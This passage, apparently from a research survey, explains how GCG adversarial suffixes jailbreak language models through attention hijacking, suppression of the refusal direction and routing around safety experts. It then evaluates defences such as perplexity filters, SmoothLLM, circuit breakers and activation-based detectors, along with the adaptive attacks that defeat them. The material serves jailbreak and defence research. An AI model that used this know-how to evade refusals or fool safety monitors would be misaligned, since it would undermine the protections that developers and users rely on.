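If an activation changes whenever an attack succeeds, the change could be a side effect, so researchers look for causal evidence by altering the activation and checking whether the success rate changes. Two common interventions are knockout, which blocks part of the calculation, such as attention between two groups of tokens, and activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, a researcher could ask the cookery assistant that declines requests for peanut recipes for one, with and without a suffix. The researcher could then copy one activation from the run with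 the suffix into the run without it. If the assistant now agrees, that activation carries at least part of the suffix's effect.

### Attention from the suffix to the end of the prompt

In a left-to-right model, each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. A suffix comes after the request, so it can't change the request's activations. It can only affect later tokens, which are the end of the chat template (the fixed text that marks where the reply begins) and the reply.

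Ben-Tov and colleagues used knockouts and patching to trace how the suffix affects a dense model, and found that GCG depends on information flowing from the suffix to the last template tokens before the reply. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, since the template tokens come immediately before them. In the earlier *AttnGCG*, Wang and colleagues made the search favour suffixes that drew more attention, and their attack succeeded more often than ordinary GCG. But changing the suffix can change many things at once, whereas a knockout blocks one path and leaves the suffix unchanged.

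Ben-Tov and colleagues measure how strongly a suffix acts by calculating its dominance over the other parts of the prompt. Attention adds a vector to each token's activation. This vector is the sum of contributions from the earlier tokens, so we can calculate how much of it comes from the suffix. The following invented example simplifies the calculation to two coordinates.

| Source | Contribution to the last template token | Share of the total |
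|---|---|---|
| Suffix | (3, 1) | 70% |
| Request | (1, 0) | 20% |
| Rest of the prompt | (0, 1) | 10% |
| Total | (4, 2) | 100% |

Each share is the dot product of the contribution with the total, divided by the squared length of the total. These shares are more informative than the attention weights in *AttnGCG*, because a token can receive a lot of attention and still add very little to the total.

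GCG suffixes were unusually dominant, and Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking. More universal suffixes, meaning those that worked on more requests, also tended to hijack more strongly, with a correlation of 0.55 on Gemma 2 and 0.62 on Qwen2.5. Differences in hijacking strength would therefore account for only about 30% and 38% of the variation in universality. Two interventions suggest that hijacking helps make a suffix universal, although the correlation alone does not show this. Suffixes optimised to hijack more strongly were more universal, and a mitigation that weakens hijacking, discussed below, made the attack less successful.

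Ben-Tov and colleagues leave open how the feed-forward networks contribute and how hijacking relates to the directions in activation space that other researchers have linked to refusal. They identify the path through which the suffix acts, but not what information passes along it.

### The refusal direction

One candidate is information that suppresses the model's tendency to refuse. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, build on work from 2024 in which Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in activation space that governs refusal. The method is simple. The researchers average a model's activations over harmful requests and again over harmless ones, then subtract:

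r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

The strength of refusal in any activation x is then x · r / |r|. Suppose the harmful mean is (4, 3) and the harmless mean is (1, −1). Their difference, r, is (3, 4), with length 5. A harmful request with an activation of (5, 3) scores 5.4. If a suffix moves the activation to (3, −2), the score drops to 0.2, close to the harmless average of −0.2, and the model is more likely to comply.

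Arditi and colleagues found causal evidence for this direction. When they removed it from the activations, models stopped refusing most harmful requests, and when they added it, models refused harmless ones, such as a request to list the benefits of yoga. This held for all 13 open chat models they tested, which were dense and had up to 72 billion parameters. In a preliminary study, they also found that adversarial suffixes suppress the direction.

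Cakar and colleagues used suffix searches to test where in the model the refusal direction matters. One search tried to suppress it only at the last token of the instruction at layer 14 of Llama 2-7B, and another tried to suppress it at every token and layer. The second did better under a judge that looks for refusal phrases. They concluded that the model represents refusal throughout its layers, but the other judges' scores don't support that conclusion.

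| Condition | Refusal phrases | Llama Guard | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary GCG | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Suffix aimed at one site | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| Suffix aimed at every site | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Direction removed, no suffix | 98% | 54% | 62% |

The phrase judge counted 39% of the replies as successes before any attack, while the other two judges counted none. Under the HarmBench classifier, the two searches rank in reverse order, and both success rates are so close to zero that we can't infer much from them about the model's structure. The comparison also covers only one model, with 200 search steps and one suffix per method.

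An earlier workshop version, *Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives*, reports the opposite result in its abstract. Suppressing the direction at a single site worked better, and the paper concludes that refusal is localised. Even if the broader search clearly worked better, that wouldn't settle whether refusal is localised, because targeting more sites may simply give the search a richer gradient, as Cakar and colleagues acknowledge. A suffix that lowers the refusal score at one layer will also tend to lower it at later ones, because each layer adds to the output of the one before.

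Other researchers dispute that there is only one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those given because a request is unsafe, unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety-related directions were more similar to one another than to the rest. But steering a model along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too many harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core set of features that all the directions share, with additional features determining the style of the refusal. A single direction may therefore be enough to change how often a model refuses, even if it doesn't fully describe how the model refuses.

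According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal. In the same year, Zhao and colleagues found a direction for harmfulness at the instruction and another for refusal at the tokens just after it. Their interventions showed that the two can change independently, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that the suffix acts in the same part of the prompt as the refusal direction, so a suffix might suppress refusal without stopping the model from recognizing harm.

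*From Stories to Features* (2026) measures how a GCG suffix changes activations at the last template token. Across models, the activations moved towards concepts such as harmful-content generation and secret disclosure. This fits the idea that the model still registers harm, but the evidence is observational. The shift could also reflect the harmful answer the model is about to give, which would make it a result of the jailbreak rather than its cause.

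When a suffix is transferred to another request or model, its success correlates strongly with how much the request alone activates the refusal direction, how much the suffix pushes against that direction, and how far the suffix moves the activation in other directions. The third correlation suggests that a suffix may need to change more than refusal.

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* connects the attention results to the refusal direction. An attention sink is a token that later tokens attend to heavily, often out of proportion to its meaning. Gu, Pang and colleagues found sinks in left-to-right language models of every size they tested, typically at the first token. Suffix tokens tend to become sinks too. Strengthening the influence of these sinks made attacks succeed more often, and weakening it cut the success rate by up to 84% in relative terms, which would take a rate of 50%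 down to 8%.

On this account, the suffix weakens refusal through attention. The attention sinks cause small shifts in activations along the refusal direction, which add up over the layers until the activations no longer point towards refusal. Changing the influence of the sinks is a causal test of their role in the attack. It is harder to tell whether the shift along the refusal direction also plays a causal role, because weakening the sinks could change other things that matter to the attack.

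### Different jailbreaks use different features

A suffix may work differently from other jailbreaks, even if they all end in compliance. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods to about 300 harmful requests and trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict which attempts would succeed. The probes used only the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For attack methods included in their training, they predicted the outcome correctly at least 70% of the time on five models, and over 80% on three of them.

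The probes did much worse on methods left out of their training. Their average accuracy on these methods was between 41% and 64% on four of the models, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was higher, at 74% to 79%, on Ministral-8B, which had no explicit safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt, but add that universal features may exist in a form their probes could not detect.

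These results apply only loosely to GCG. In a 2024 version of the study, Kirch, Field and Casper tested only Gemma-7B and found that the activations of GCG prompts formed their own cluster. GCG was also one of the methods they left out of training, but that test used only 62 prompts, so its margin of error was about 12 percentage points either way. GCG had succeeded on 10% of the requests, compared with the 63% that Wang and colleagues measured on the same model with different requests and a different judge. The 2025 version describes its attacks as model-agnostic, so the GCG strings may not have been optimised for the models under test.

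Kirch and colleagues then changed the activations to check whether the probes had found something causal. On average, the five models complied with 21.0% of harmful requests without a jailbreak. Pushing activations away from the region that a probe associated with success cut this to 15.2% with a linear probe and 4.8% with a small neural network. Pushing them in the opposite direction increased compliance. The probes had therefore found features that affect compliance, and some of those features are probably non-linear. But the interventions were tested without jailbreaks, so they don't show that a GCG suffix works by changing the same features.

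The results are compatible with a shared refusal direction if different jailbreaks affect it in different ways. A role-playing prompt might make a request seem acceptable while a suffix overwhelms the template tokens, and both could weaken the refusal signal. A probe trained on one mechanism would then have trouble recognising another.

### How suffixes fool safety classifiers

GCG can also attack the separate classifiers that some developers use to screen prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* (ICML 2026) examines four classifiers based on BERT, a family of fairly small language models. The researchers used activation patching and attribution patching, a faster version that estimates the same effects from gradients.

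They found the same two stages in all four classifiers. First, the feed-forward networks in the early layers build up a misleading signal at the suffix tokens. Attention then spreads this signal to the other tokens through the suffix tokens' keys. A token's key affects how much other tokens draw from it. Separate GCG runs ended up relying on the same small set of feed-forward neurons.

Those neurons responded to patterns that people could interpret. The researchers used them to write readable text that fooled the classifiers. The same text also worked on NemoGuard safety monitors about ten times as large, so the weakness isn't limited to one small network.

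The paper presents its account as a departure from earlier work, which centred on attention hijacking, but the two accounts may describe different parts of the same process. Blocking attention from the suffix stops its information from reaching other tokens, wherever that information was formed, so Ben-Tov and colleagues' knockouts would work even if the feed-forward networks had produced the signal. Their results show that the path through attention is necessary, while the classifier study examines where the signal starts.

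The difference could also come from the models. A BERT classifier outputs a label instead of beginning a reply. Its tokens also attend in both directions, so a suffix can change the activations of the request, which is impossible in a left-to-right chat model. Diffusion models such as LLaDA also attend in both directions, so a suffix might work differently on them too.

*Targeting Alignment* (2025) proposes a reason the classifier results might carry over to chat models. It hypothesizes that safety training builds a safety classifier into the model, which determines whether the model complies with a prompt or refuses it. If so, a suffix might fool this classifier in the same two stages. Patching the early feed-forward activations at the suffix tokens of a chat model would test this directly.

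An earlier study of toxicity classifiers pointed to a different component. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) used activation patching to find the attention heads (units that carry out attention in parallel) most vulnerable to an attack. Switching those heads off made the classifiers more accurate on attacked text and preserved their accuracy on ordinary text. This result doesn't contradict the ICML paper's, because the attack did not use GCG suffixes and the analysis looked for vulnerable heads rather than feed-forward neurons.

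### Safety experts in mixture-of-experts models

In MoE models, a natural question is whether some experts specialise in refusal. The usual way to look for these safety experts is to compare how often the router selects each expert on two sets of prompts:

difference = (share of tokens sent to the expert on harmful prompts) − (share on harmless prompts)

The comparison can easily mislead if the harmful and harmless prompts also differ in other ways. If most of the harmful prompts begin with "How can I", an expert that handles those words will look like a safety expert. *Large Language Lobotomy* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) therefore pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one in nearly the same words. For the cookery assistant, a pair might be "How do I make peanut biscuits?" and "How do I make ginger biscuits?" Even matched prompts leave room for error, as an invented set of results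 shows.

| Expert | Peanut request | Ginger request | Difference | What the expert does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 68% | +2 points | Handles ordinary grammar |
| B | 24% | 4% | +20 points | Responds to words for nuts |
| C | 6% | 1% | +5 points | Makes the reply a refusal |

Ranking by the difference puts B first, although only C produces the refusal. Te Lintelo and colleagues similarly object to counting activations, because a general-purpose expert may run constantly but contribute little to refusals, and a rarely used one may be decisive.

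Their alternative uses both the order and the frequency of the router's choices. Phi-3.5-MoE has 32 layers and selects two experts per token in each, so a 25-token prompt produces 1,600 choices. They trained a small neural network to classify prompts as harmful or harmless from these sequences, then estimated how much each expert contributed to the classification. This can pick up patterns that a simple count misses, but it is still correlational. The harmful prompt in each pair differs in its subject as well as in being refused, so the network could be learning to recognise dangerous topics. Comparing harmful prompts that a model refused with similar ones it answered would better separate the effect of topic from that of refusal.

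In *GateBreaker*, Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues traced refusal to a small subset of neurons inside the experts. Both teams tested eight open MoE models and found causal evidence, since refusals fell sharply when they disabled the components they had identified.

So at least some of these experts contribute to refusal, and the remaining experts don't fully make up for their loss. But when a researcher removes an expert from the router's options, another takes its place, so the model gains a different calculation as well as losing one. Removing randomly chosen experts for comparison helps to separate a specific effect on refusal from general disruption.

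Te Lintelo and colleagues see concentrated refusal as a weakness of MoE models because, in their view, dense models spread it more widely. But refusal could be concentrated in both architectures. In dense models, a single direction has a large effect on refusal, and Dumitrescu and colleagues refer to a small set of safety neurons involved in refusing. A fair comparison would disable the same share of neurons in a dense model and an MoE model with similar safety training.

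### One mechanism or two

Most of the work on dense models examines what happens when a suffix is present, while the MoE studies identify components that refusal depends on. None of this work establishes that a GCG suffix succeeds on an MoE model by steering tokens away from its safety experts.

Both sets of results could still reflect one mechanism. Attention works the same way in both architectures, so a suffix could dominate the template tokens of an MoE model as it does in a dense one. Experts add their output to the same activations in which researchers measure the refusal direction, so safety experts may be one source of that direction. On this view, the suffix would reduce the refusal signal through attention, and a change in experts would be one of several effects.

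In a mixture-of-experts model, the suffix could also work through the router, which dense models lack. The router selects experts based on activations that the suffix has changed, so it may select experts that contribute less to refusal.

DeepSeek-MoE would be a good model for testing these possibilities, because GCG often succeeds on it. A researcher could record which experts process the template tokens without a suffix, then add a successful suffix and force those tokens through the same experts. If the model refused again, the attack would depend on the change in routing. If it still complied, attention and the calculations inside the original experts would be enough for the attack to work.

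The answer affects how much the disabling experiments reveal about suffix attacks. Someone who controls the model can remove an expert, while a suffix can only influence the router through the activations. An expert could be essential to refusal and still be hard to route around with any 20-token suffix. Defences that train the router to keep using safety experts under attack, discussed later, are most useful against suffixes that route tokens away from those experts.

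## Trials of defences that apply to any architecture

Most defences against suffix attacks work the same way whether or not a model has a router. Some screen or alter the prompt, some change the model's training or internal calculations, and others screen the reply. Their designers usually test them on ordinary GCG strings, which are unreadable and come from a search that ignores the defence. Many defences stop nearly all of these strings but tend to do much worse against fluent attacks, which use readable language, and adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account.

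### Adaptive tests

Blocking a set of old attack strings shows only that those strings no longer work. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, therefore attacked 12 published defences with methods chosen for each one and plenty of computing power. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. In the new tests, attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of the defences. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand.

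| Defence | What it does | Attack it is meant to stop | ASR under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks or repeats the trusted instructions | Prompt injection | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by search | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Retrains the model | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Retrains the model | Prompt injection | every case tested |
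| MetaSecAlign | Retrains the model | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screens text with a classifier | Prompt injection | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a classifier | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the input diverts a model from a hidden task | Prompt injection | every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | Prompt injection | 95% |

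Only two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks. Injected instructions can look harmless, so the main result is stronger evidence about prompt injection than about suffix attacks.

Nasr and colleagues also consider gradient-based attacks on text unreliable and relied mainly on methods that produce readable prompts, so their results seldom show whether a GCG string would get past a defence. RPO is an exception, since a gradient-based attack succeeded against it 96% of the time.

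A successful adaptive attack proves that a defence is vulnerable, but a failed one is weaker evidence that the defence is secure, because the attack may just have been poor. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time.

Researchers disagree about how much knowledge to grant the attacker. Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, as is usual in computer security. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, call this only an aspiration for language models. They argue that someone with a model's weights wouldn't need a suffix because they could fine-tune its refusals away, so they focus on attackers who lack access to key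 parts of the system. Their argument applies to hosted services, but a company can't count on the details of a widely used defence staying secret.

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds too surprising. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of an ordinary phrase probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The perplexity is about 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If the four tokens are gibberish, with probabilities of 0.001, 0.0002, 0.0005 and 0.001, the perplexity is about 1,800. GCG picks tokens for their effect on the reply and ignores how well they follow one another, so its suffixes score very high.

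A long request can hide a short suffix, because perplexity is averaged over the whole prompt. If 80 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 4 came before 20 tokens of that gibberish, the prompt would score only about 13. A windowed filter avoids this by scoring short stretches of the prompt separately.

Jain and colleagues tested plain and windowed perplexity filters on five dense models with 6 or 7 billion parameters. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request without a suffix, so all of those requests passed. The windowed filter, which scored ten tokens at a time, caught all the GCG prompts. The plain filter missed about 1% on one model and none on the others.

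The plain filter also flagged an average of 6.3% of harmless instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%, ranging from 2.5% to 16% across models. If one prompt in 1,000 contained a suffix, and a filter caught every suffix but also flagged 6.3% of harmless prompts, more than 98% of the flagged prompts would be harmless. Jain and colleagues call blocking this many harmless prompts untenable and suggest sending flagged prompts for further checks instead of refusing them.

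A perplexity filter can flag text that is unusual but harmless. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), the sentence "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 under the small model GPT-2, and adding one letter to make "goodd" raises it to 1,045. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), code, web addresses and mathematics can also cause false alarms. But the filter needs little or no extra computation if the service already calculates token probabilities while processing the prompt.

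Jain and colleagues adapted GCG to avoid detection, but it could not reliably evade the filter and jailbreak the model at the same time. The best version they tried succeeded on 52% of requests with no filter, and 32% of its prompts passed the windowed filter. If those two outcomes were independent, about 17% of attacks would succeed against the filtered model.

Six months later, *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reported a much less favourable result. Its harmless test requires a model to avoid writing the word "purple". A perplexity filter perfectly separated ordinary adversarial suffixes from natural prompts, but an adaptive attack produced suffixes with lower perplexity than the natural prompts, so any threshold that accepted normal text would also accept those suffixes.

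Fluent attacks also get past perplexity filters. In the Gemini tests, the filter worked extremely well against unreadable strings and poorly against readable ones. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) describes readable suffixes with a median perplexity of 23, between 1,000 and 10,000 times lower than GCG's. A perplexity filter still catches unmodified GCG strings and takes little compute, but it offers little protection from an attacker who knows it is there.

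### Random changes and voting

GCG tunes a suffix to an exact sequence of tokens, and changing one character can split a token into several others. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that with some kinds of random change, altering 10% of a suffix's characters brought GCG's ASR below 1%. The paper's defence makes several copies of each prompt, randomly changes some characters in each copy and gets a reply to each. A judge decides which replies are harmful. If at least half are harmless, the system returns one of those.

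The vote amplifies whatever a single random change does. If one altered copy stops the attack with probability α, the chance that a vote of N copies stops it is

Σ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. In an invented example, a prompt has a 30-character request and a 30-character suffix, and the defence replaces six of the 60 characters at random. The attack fails if enough of the replaced characters fall in the suffix.

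| Suffix characters that must change to break the attack | Chance that one copy stops the attack | Chance that a vote of ten copies stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 99.99% |
| 3 | 66% | 92% |
| 4 | 34% | 22% |

Voting almost always stops the fragile suffix in the first row. In the last row, most altered copies of the attack still succeed, so voting protects the model less than a single altered copy would. A fluent attack resembles the last row, because a person or a model can usually understand a sentence with a few typos.

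Robey and colleagues measured this difference. Without the defence, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and about half the time on Llama 2. With more than six copies of the prompt and randomly replaced characters, both rates fell below 1%. Even two copies, with 10% of characters replaced, cut the rates to 13.9% and 3.1%. But against PAIR, in which one language model writes and revises a readable jailbreak for another, the defence only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. Across four models, it cut PAIR's success by 60%, compared with 32% for a perplexity filter.

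The defence also makes ordinary answers worse. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna and from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls this an unfavourable trade-off and proposes changes that preserve a prompt's meaning. Robey and colleagues avoided the loss on one test of instruction-following by using the altered copies only for the vote. If nearly any copy gave a harmless reply, the system answered the original prompt.

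That version still needs a reply to every copy, so a vote over ten copies takes roughly ten times as much compute per request. The judge can also misclassify replies. When Robey and colleagues changed too many characters, the model often replied that the question made no sense, and some judges counted that as a successful jailbreak.

Robey and colleagues found that attacks designed for SmoothLLM were no stronger against it than ordinary GCG. They could not compute gradients through the defence's random changes and vote, so they attacked a simplified version and transferred the suffixes to the real one. The attacks may have done no better because the simplified version was a poor substitute. Nasr and colleagues did not include SmoothLLM among their 12 defences, so their results don't show how it would fare against a stronger attack.

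### Training on attacks

Adversarial training runs an attack during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. It has long been the strongest defence for image classifiers, where an attack may take only one to five gradient calculations. Jain and colleagues point out that GCG takes five or six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in computer vision, and in 2023 they considered adversarial training for language models an open problem. They also note that in other fields adversarial training usually makes models worse at ordinary tasks and protects only against a narrow class of attacks.

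Mazeika and colleagues trained R2D2, the dense model described earlier, against GCG. The attack then never succeeded on the standard requests, but rewriting those requests in ordinary English still worked more than half the time.

Training on a fixed collection of attacks gives even less protection. The ASR against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% on a standard set of prompt injections to 96% when Nasr and colleagues adapted their attack to the model. They conclude that only training with freshly optimised attacks has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. A trial of a model trained this way therefore needs both a fresh GCG search and kinds of attack that were not used in its training.

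Another approach, often called latent adversarial training, is to attack the model's activations during training. The trainer uses gradients to push the activations towards a harmful answer and teaches the model to refuse anyway. Activations are continuous, so a few gradient steps can replace GCG's long search through tokens. The method doesn't depend on how an attack is worded, so it has a better chance of covering both gibberish and fluent prompts.

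The protection from adversarial training on a model's activations depends on how large a change to the activations the trainer allows. A readable prompt might change them more than anything in training did, or make a harmful request look harmless so that the model doesn't refuse it. Allowing larger changes covers more attacks but could also teach the model to refuse harmless requests. Trials should therefore include readable attack prompts, harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and new attacks on the activations.

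### Refusals deeper in the reply

Safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, so one remedy is to train a model to refuse even after it has started to comply. For the cookery assistant that declines requests for peanut recipes, a training example might begin "Sure, here is a recipe for peanut biscuits. First, mix" and then switch to "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

Qi and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2, a dense model, in this way, and GCG succeeded less often on it. But ordinary GCG is a weak test of this defence because it isn't designed to prevent a later refusal. An adaptive test would need to use an attack that accounts for a later refusal and judge its success on complete replies.

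A model can refuse halfway through an answer only if it recognises that the answer is harmful, and a fluent attack may use a persuasive story that hides the harm throughout the reply. Training a model to refuse midway could also make it abandon acceptable answers, for example when a novelist's scene turns violent. Tests of ordinary use should include long answers, since a false refusal may not appear in the first sentence.

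### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers are designed to stop harmful output regardless of the prompt. Fine-tuning trains the model to redirect the activations that lead to harmful text, so that it can't continue with a coherent harmful answer. In principle, this should work equally well against a GCG suffix and a role-playing story, because both must elicit the same kind of content.

The dispute over circuit breakers began with attacks on a model's embeddings. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) reports that the original evaluation included one such attack, and that Schwinn and Geisler later raised its success rate to 100% on both released models with three modifications. Those models are fine-tuned versions of two dense models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3-8B. A defender could reply that users cannot enter altered embeddings through a chat window, and that anyone able to alter them could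 fine-tune the model instead.

That reply is no longer enough to defend circuit breakers, because Nasr and colleagues succeeded against them on 100% of HarmBench requests using only text. Circuit breakers may still stop ordinary GCG strings, but they do not stop a determined attacker who can write prompts.

Nasr and colleagues attribute the failure, again, to training on a fixed set of attacks. This explanation fits MetaSecAlign better than circuit breakers, which train mainly on examples of harmful content, not on attack strings. The redirection may have covered only the forms of harmful content in those examples. If so, training on more attack strings would not fix the failure.

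### Suppressing the suffix's attention

Ben-Tov and colleagues used their finding about attention hijacking to build a defence that needs no training. While the model writes its reply, the defence takes the contributions that the user's tokens make to the last template tokens and reduces the 1% with the highest attention scores to a tenth of their size. It does this for every prompt, so it doesn't have to detect a suffix or find where one starts.

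The defence was tested on three dense models, each with 1,500 GCG prompts that were chosen to succeed about 60% of the time. AlpacaEval measures the quality of replies to ordinary instructions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | GCG success without the defence | GCG success with it | Change on AlpacaEval | Change on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | −2.2 points | −1.0 points |
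| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | −1.0 points | −0.7 points |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | −1.6 points | −0.6 points |

These losses are small, and unlike SmoothLLM, the defence does not need extra replies. However, the attack prompts were fixed, and their suffixes had not been optimised against the defended models, so the results don't show how well the defence would work against an adaptive attack.

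Suppressing a suffix's dominance over the template tokens is also unlikely to work as well on fluent attacks. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that GCG suffixes dominated these tokens about 1.5 times as strongly as other suffixes, including handwritten jailbreaks. The defence should weaken a fluent attack less if the attack relies less on this dominance.

### Detectors that read activations

JBShield looks for two signals in a model's activations, one associated with harmful requests and one with jailbreaks. It flags a prompt when both are strong enough, and a second component can then change the activations to steer the model back towards safe behaviour. Its designers reported an ASR of 0% for GCG-based attacks on Llama 3-8B, including some they had adapted to the defence.

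Derya and Sunar re-examined the defence on the same model in May 2026. Ordinary GCG did not get past the detector in their tests either, but an attack they designed for it succeeded 53.4% of the time, or 30.7% with the steering component added. Recalibrating the detector with different numbers of example prompts did not solve the problem. Success rates still ranged from 43.6% to 64.1% without steering and from 26.4% to 38.0% with it.

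These percentages exclude requests for which the search did not produce a finished suffix. The search finished for 88 of 100 requests in the main test, so the 53.4% is about 47 requests.

Derya and Sunar propose a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction at three layers for each of the last five tokens of the prompt. RTV flags a prompt if the resulting 15 numbers resemble neither those of ordinary harmless prompts nor those of ordinary harmful ones. It leaves ordinary harmful prompts for the model to refuse.

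| Attack on Llama 3-8B | JBShield detects | RTV detects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCG | 98% | 88% |
| AutoDAN, an automated search for readable prompts | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR | 77% | 58% |
| Attack designed for JBShield | about 0% | 100% |

RTV performs worse than JBShield on all three standard attacks in the table, and both perform poorly against PAIR. JBShield has an advantage because it learns from examples of each type of attack, which RTV doesn't need. The 10-point gap on ordinary GCG could also be partly due to chance, since there were only 50 prompts for each standard attack.

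Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design. The best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. They argue that weakening the model's refusal signal conflicts with making it look normal, and an attacker has to do both. Most runs reached the limit of 600 steps, but the successful ones usually finished much earlier, so a somewhat longer search might not help much.

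The 7% is encouraging but preliminary, because it comes from the defence's own designers, who tested it on one dense model and only against suffix searches. Derya and Sunar cite work by Bailey and colleagues, who defeated several activation-based detectors, including some that use the same statistical distance as RTV. An attacker could also start from PAIR, which gets past RTV 42% of the time without any adaptation.

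RTV needs very little extra computation because it uses activations that the model calculates anyway. Its designers set it to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts. When it was set to flag only 1%, it caught 81% of the prompts designed for JBShield, down from all of them at the 5% setting.

### Detectors that read gradients

GradSafe checks for unsafe prompts by measuring how a model would have to change to answer them with "Sure". It calculates the gradient of the loss for that reply with respect to a small set of the model's parameters, then compares it with the average gradient for known unsafe prompts. Harmful prompts tend to produce similar gradients, so a close match suggests an unsafe request. The method requires access to the model's weights and one backward pass for each text it checks.

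Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested GradSafe on attacks spread over several messages. They measured its accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the results in the table, GradSafe scores up to three consecutive user messages at a time and keeps the highest score. Crescendo is an automated attack that starts with innocent questions and escalates gradually.

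| Model | Attacks | Harmless conversations | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | Written by people | Synthetic | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Written by people | Real | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Successful Crescendo attacks | Real | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Written by people | Real | 0.57 |

The detector looked nearly perfect on synthetic conversations, but Sheta and colleagues found that it did much worse on real ones. With a threshold chosen on synthetic data, it flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations and 90.9% of the real ones. Some of this gap comes from length, since the synthetic conversations were mostly two messages long. The real set also contained a few jailbreak attempts, which Sheta and colleagues kept because a deployed detector would face the same traffic.

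Scoring each message separately raised the AUC on Llama from 0.76 to 0.81, but a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of real conversations still caught only 51% of the attacks. On Crescendo, the AUC was 0.31, so the detector usually scored successful attacks as safer than harmless conversations.

Sheta and colleagues' study matters here mainly because it shows how much a detector's false alarm rate can rise outside the laboratory. Derya and Sunar measured RTV's false alarms on 100 short, clean instructions, and Jain and colleagues also used a standard instruction set. Both defences could flag many more harmless prompts than they did in those trials when used on real conversations, which contain typing errors, pasted code and arguments. Sheta and colleagues did not test GCG suffixes or adaptive attacks, so their study does not show how well GradSafe detects either.

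### Classifiers around the model

A service can also put a separate classifier before or after its model. A classifier that reads only the prompt may struggle with a GCG suffix, and the study of BERT-based safety classifiers described earlier found that GCG can fool such classifiers directly. A classifier that reads the reply has an easier task, because a useful harmful answer has to be in language the attacker can read, however strange the prompt was.

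*Logit-Gap Steering* reports a trial of a reply classifier on 13 models. When Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter classifier, screened the replies, GCG's success rate fell from 64.7% to 8.5%, apparently with eight tries per request. The success rate of the paper's own readable suffixes fell from 76.9% to 17.5%. Reply classifiers therefore work against both gibberish and fluent attacks, unlike a perplexity filter. But the test was not adaptive, because the attacks targeted the models and not the classifier.

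In Sheta and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard did much worse when it was given only the user's side of a conversation. Its AUC was 0.45, slightly below chance. Llama Guard is designed to process replies as well, so they don't treat this as a general weakness.

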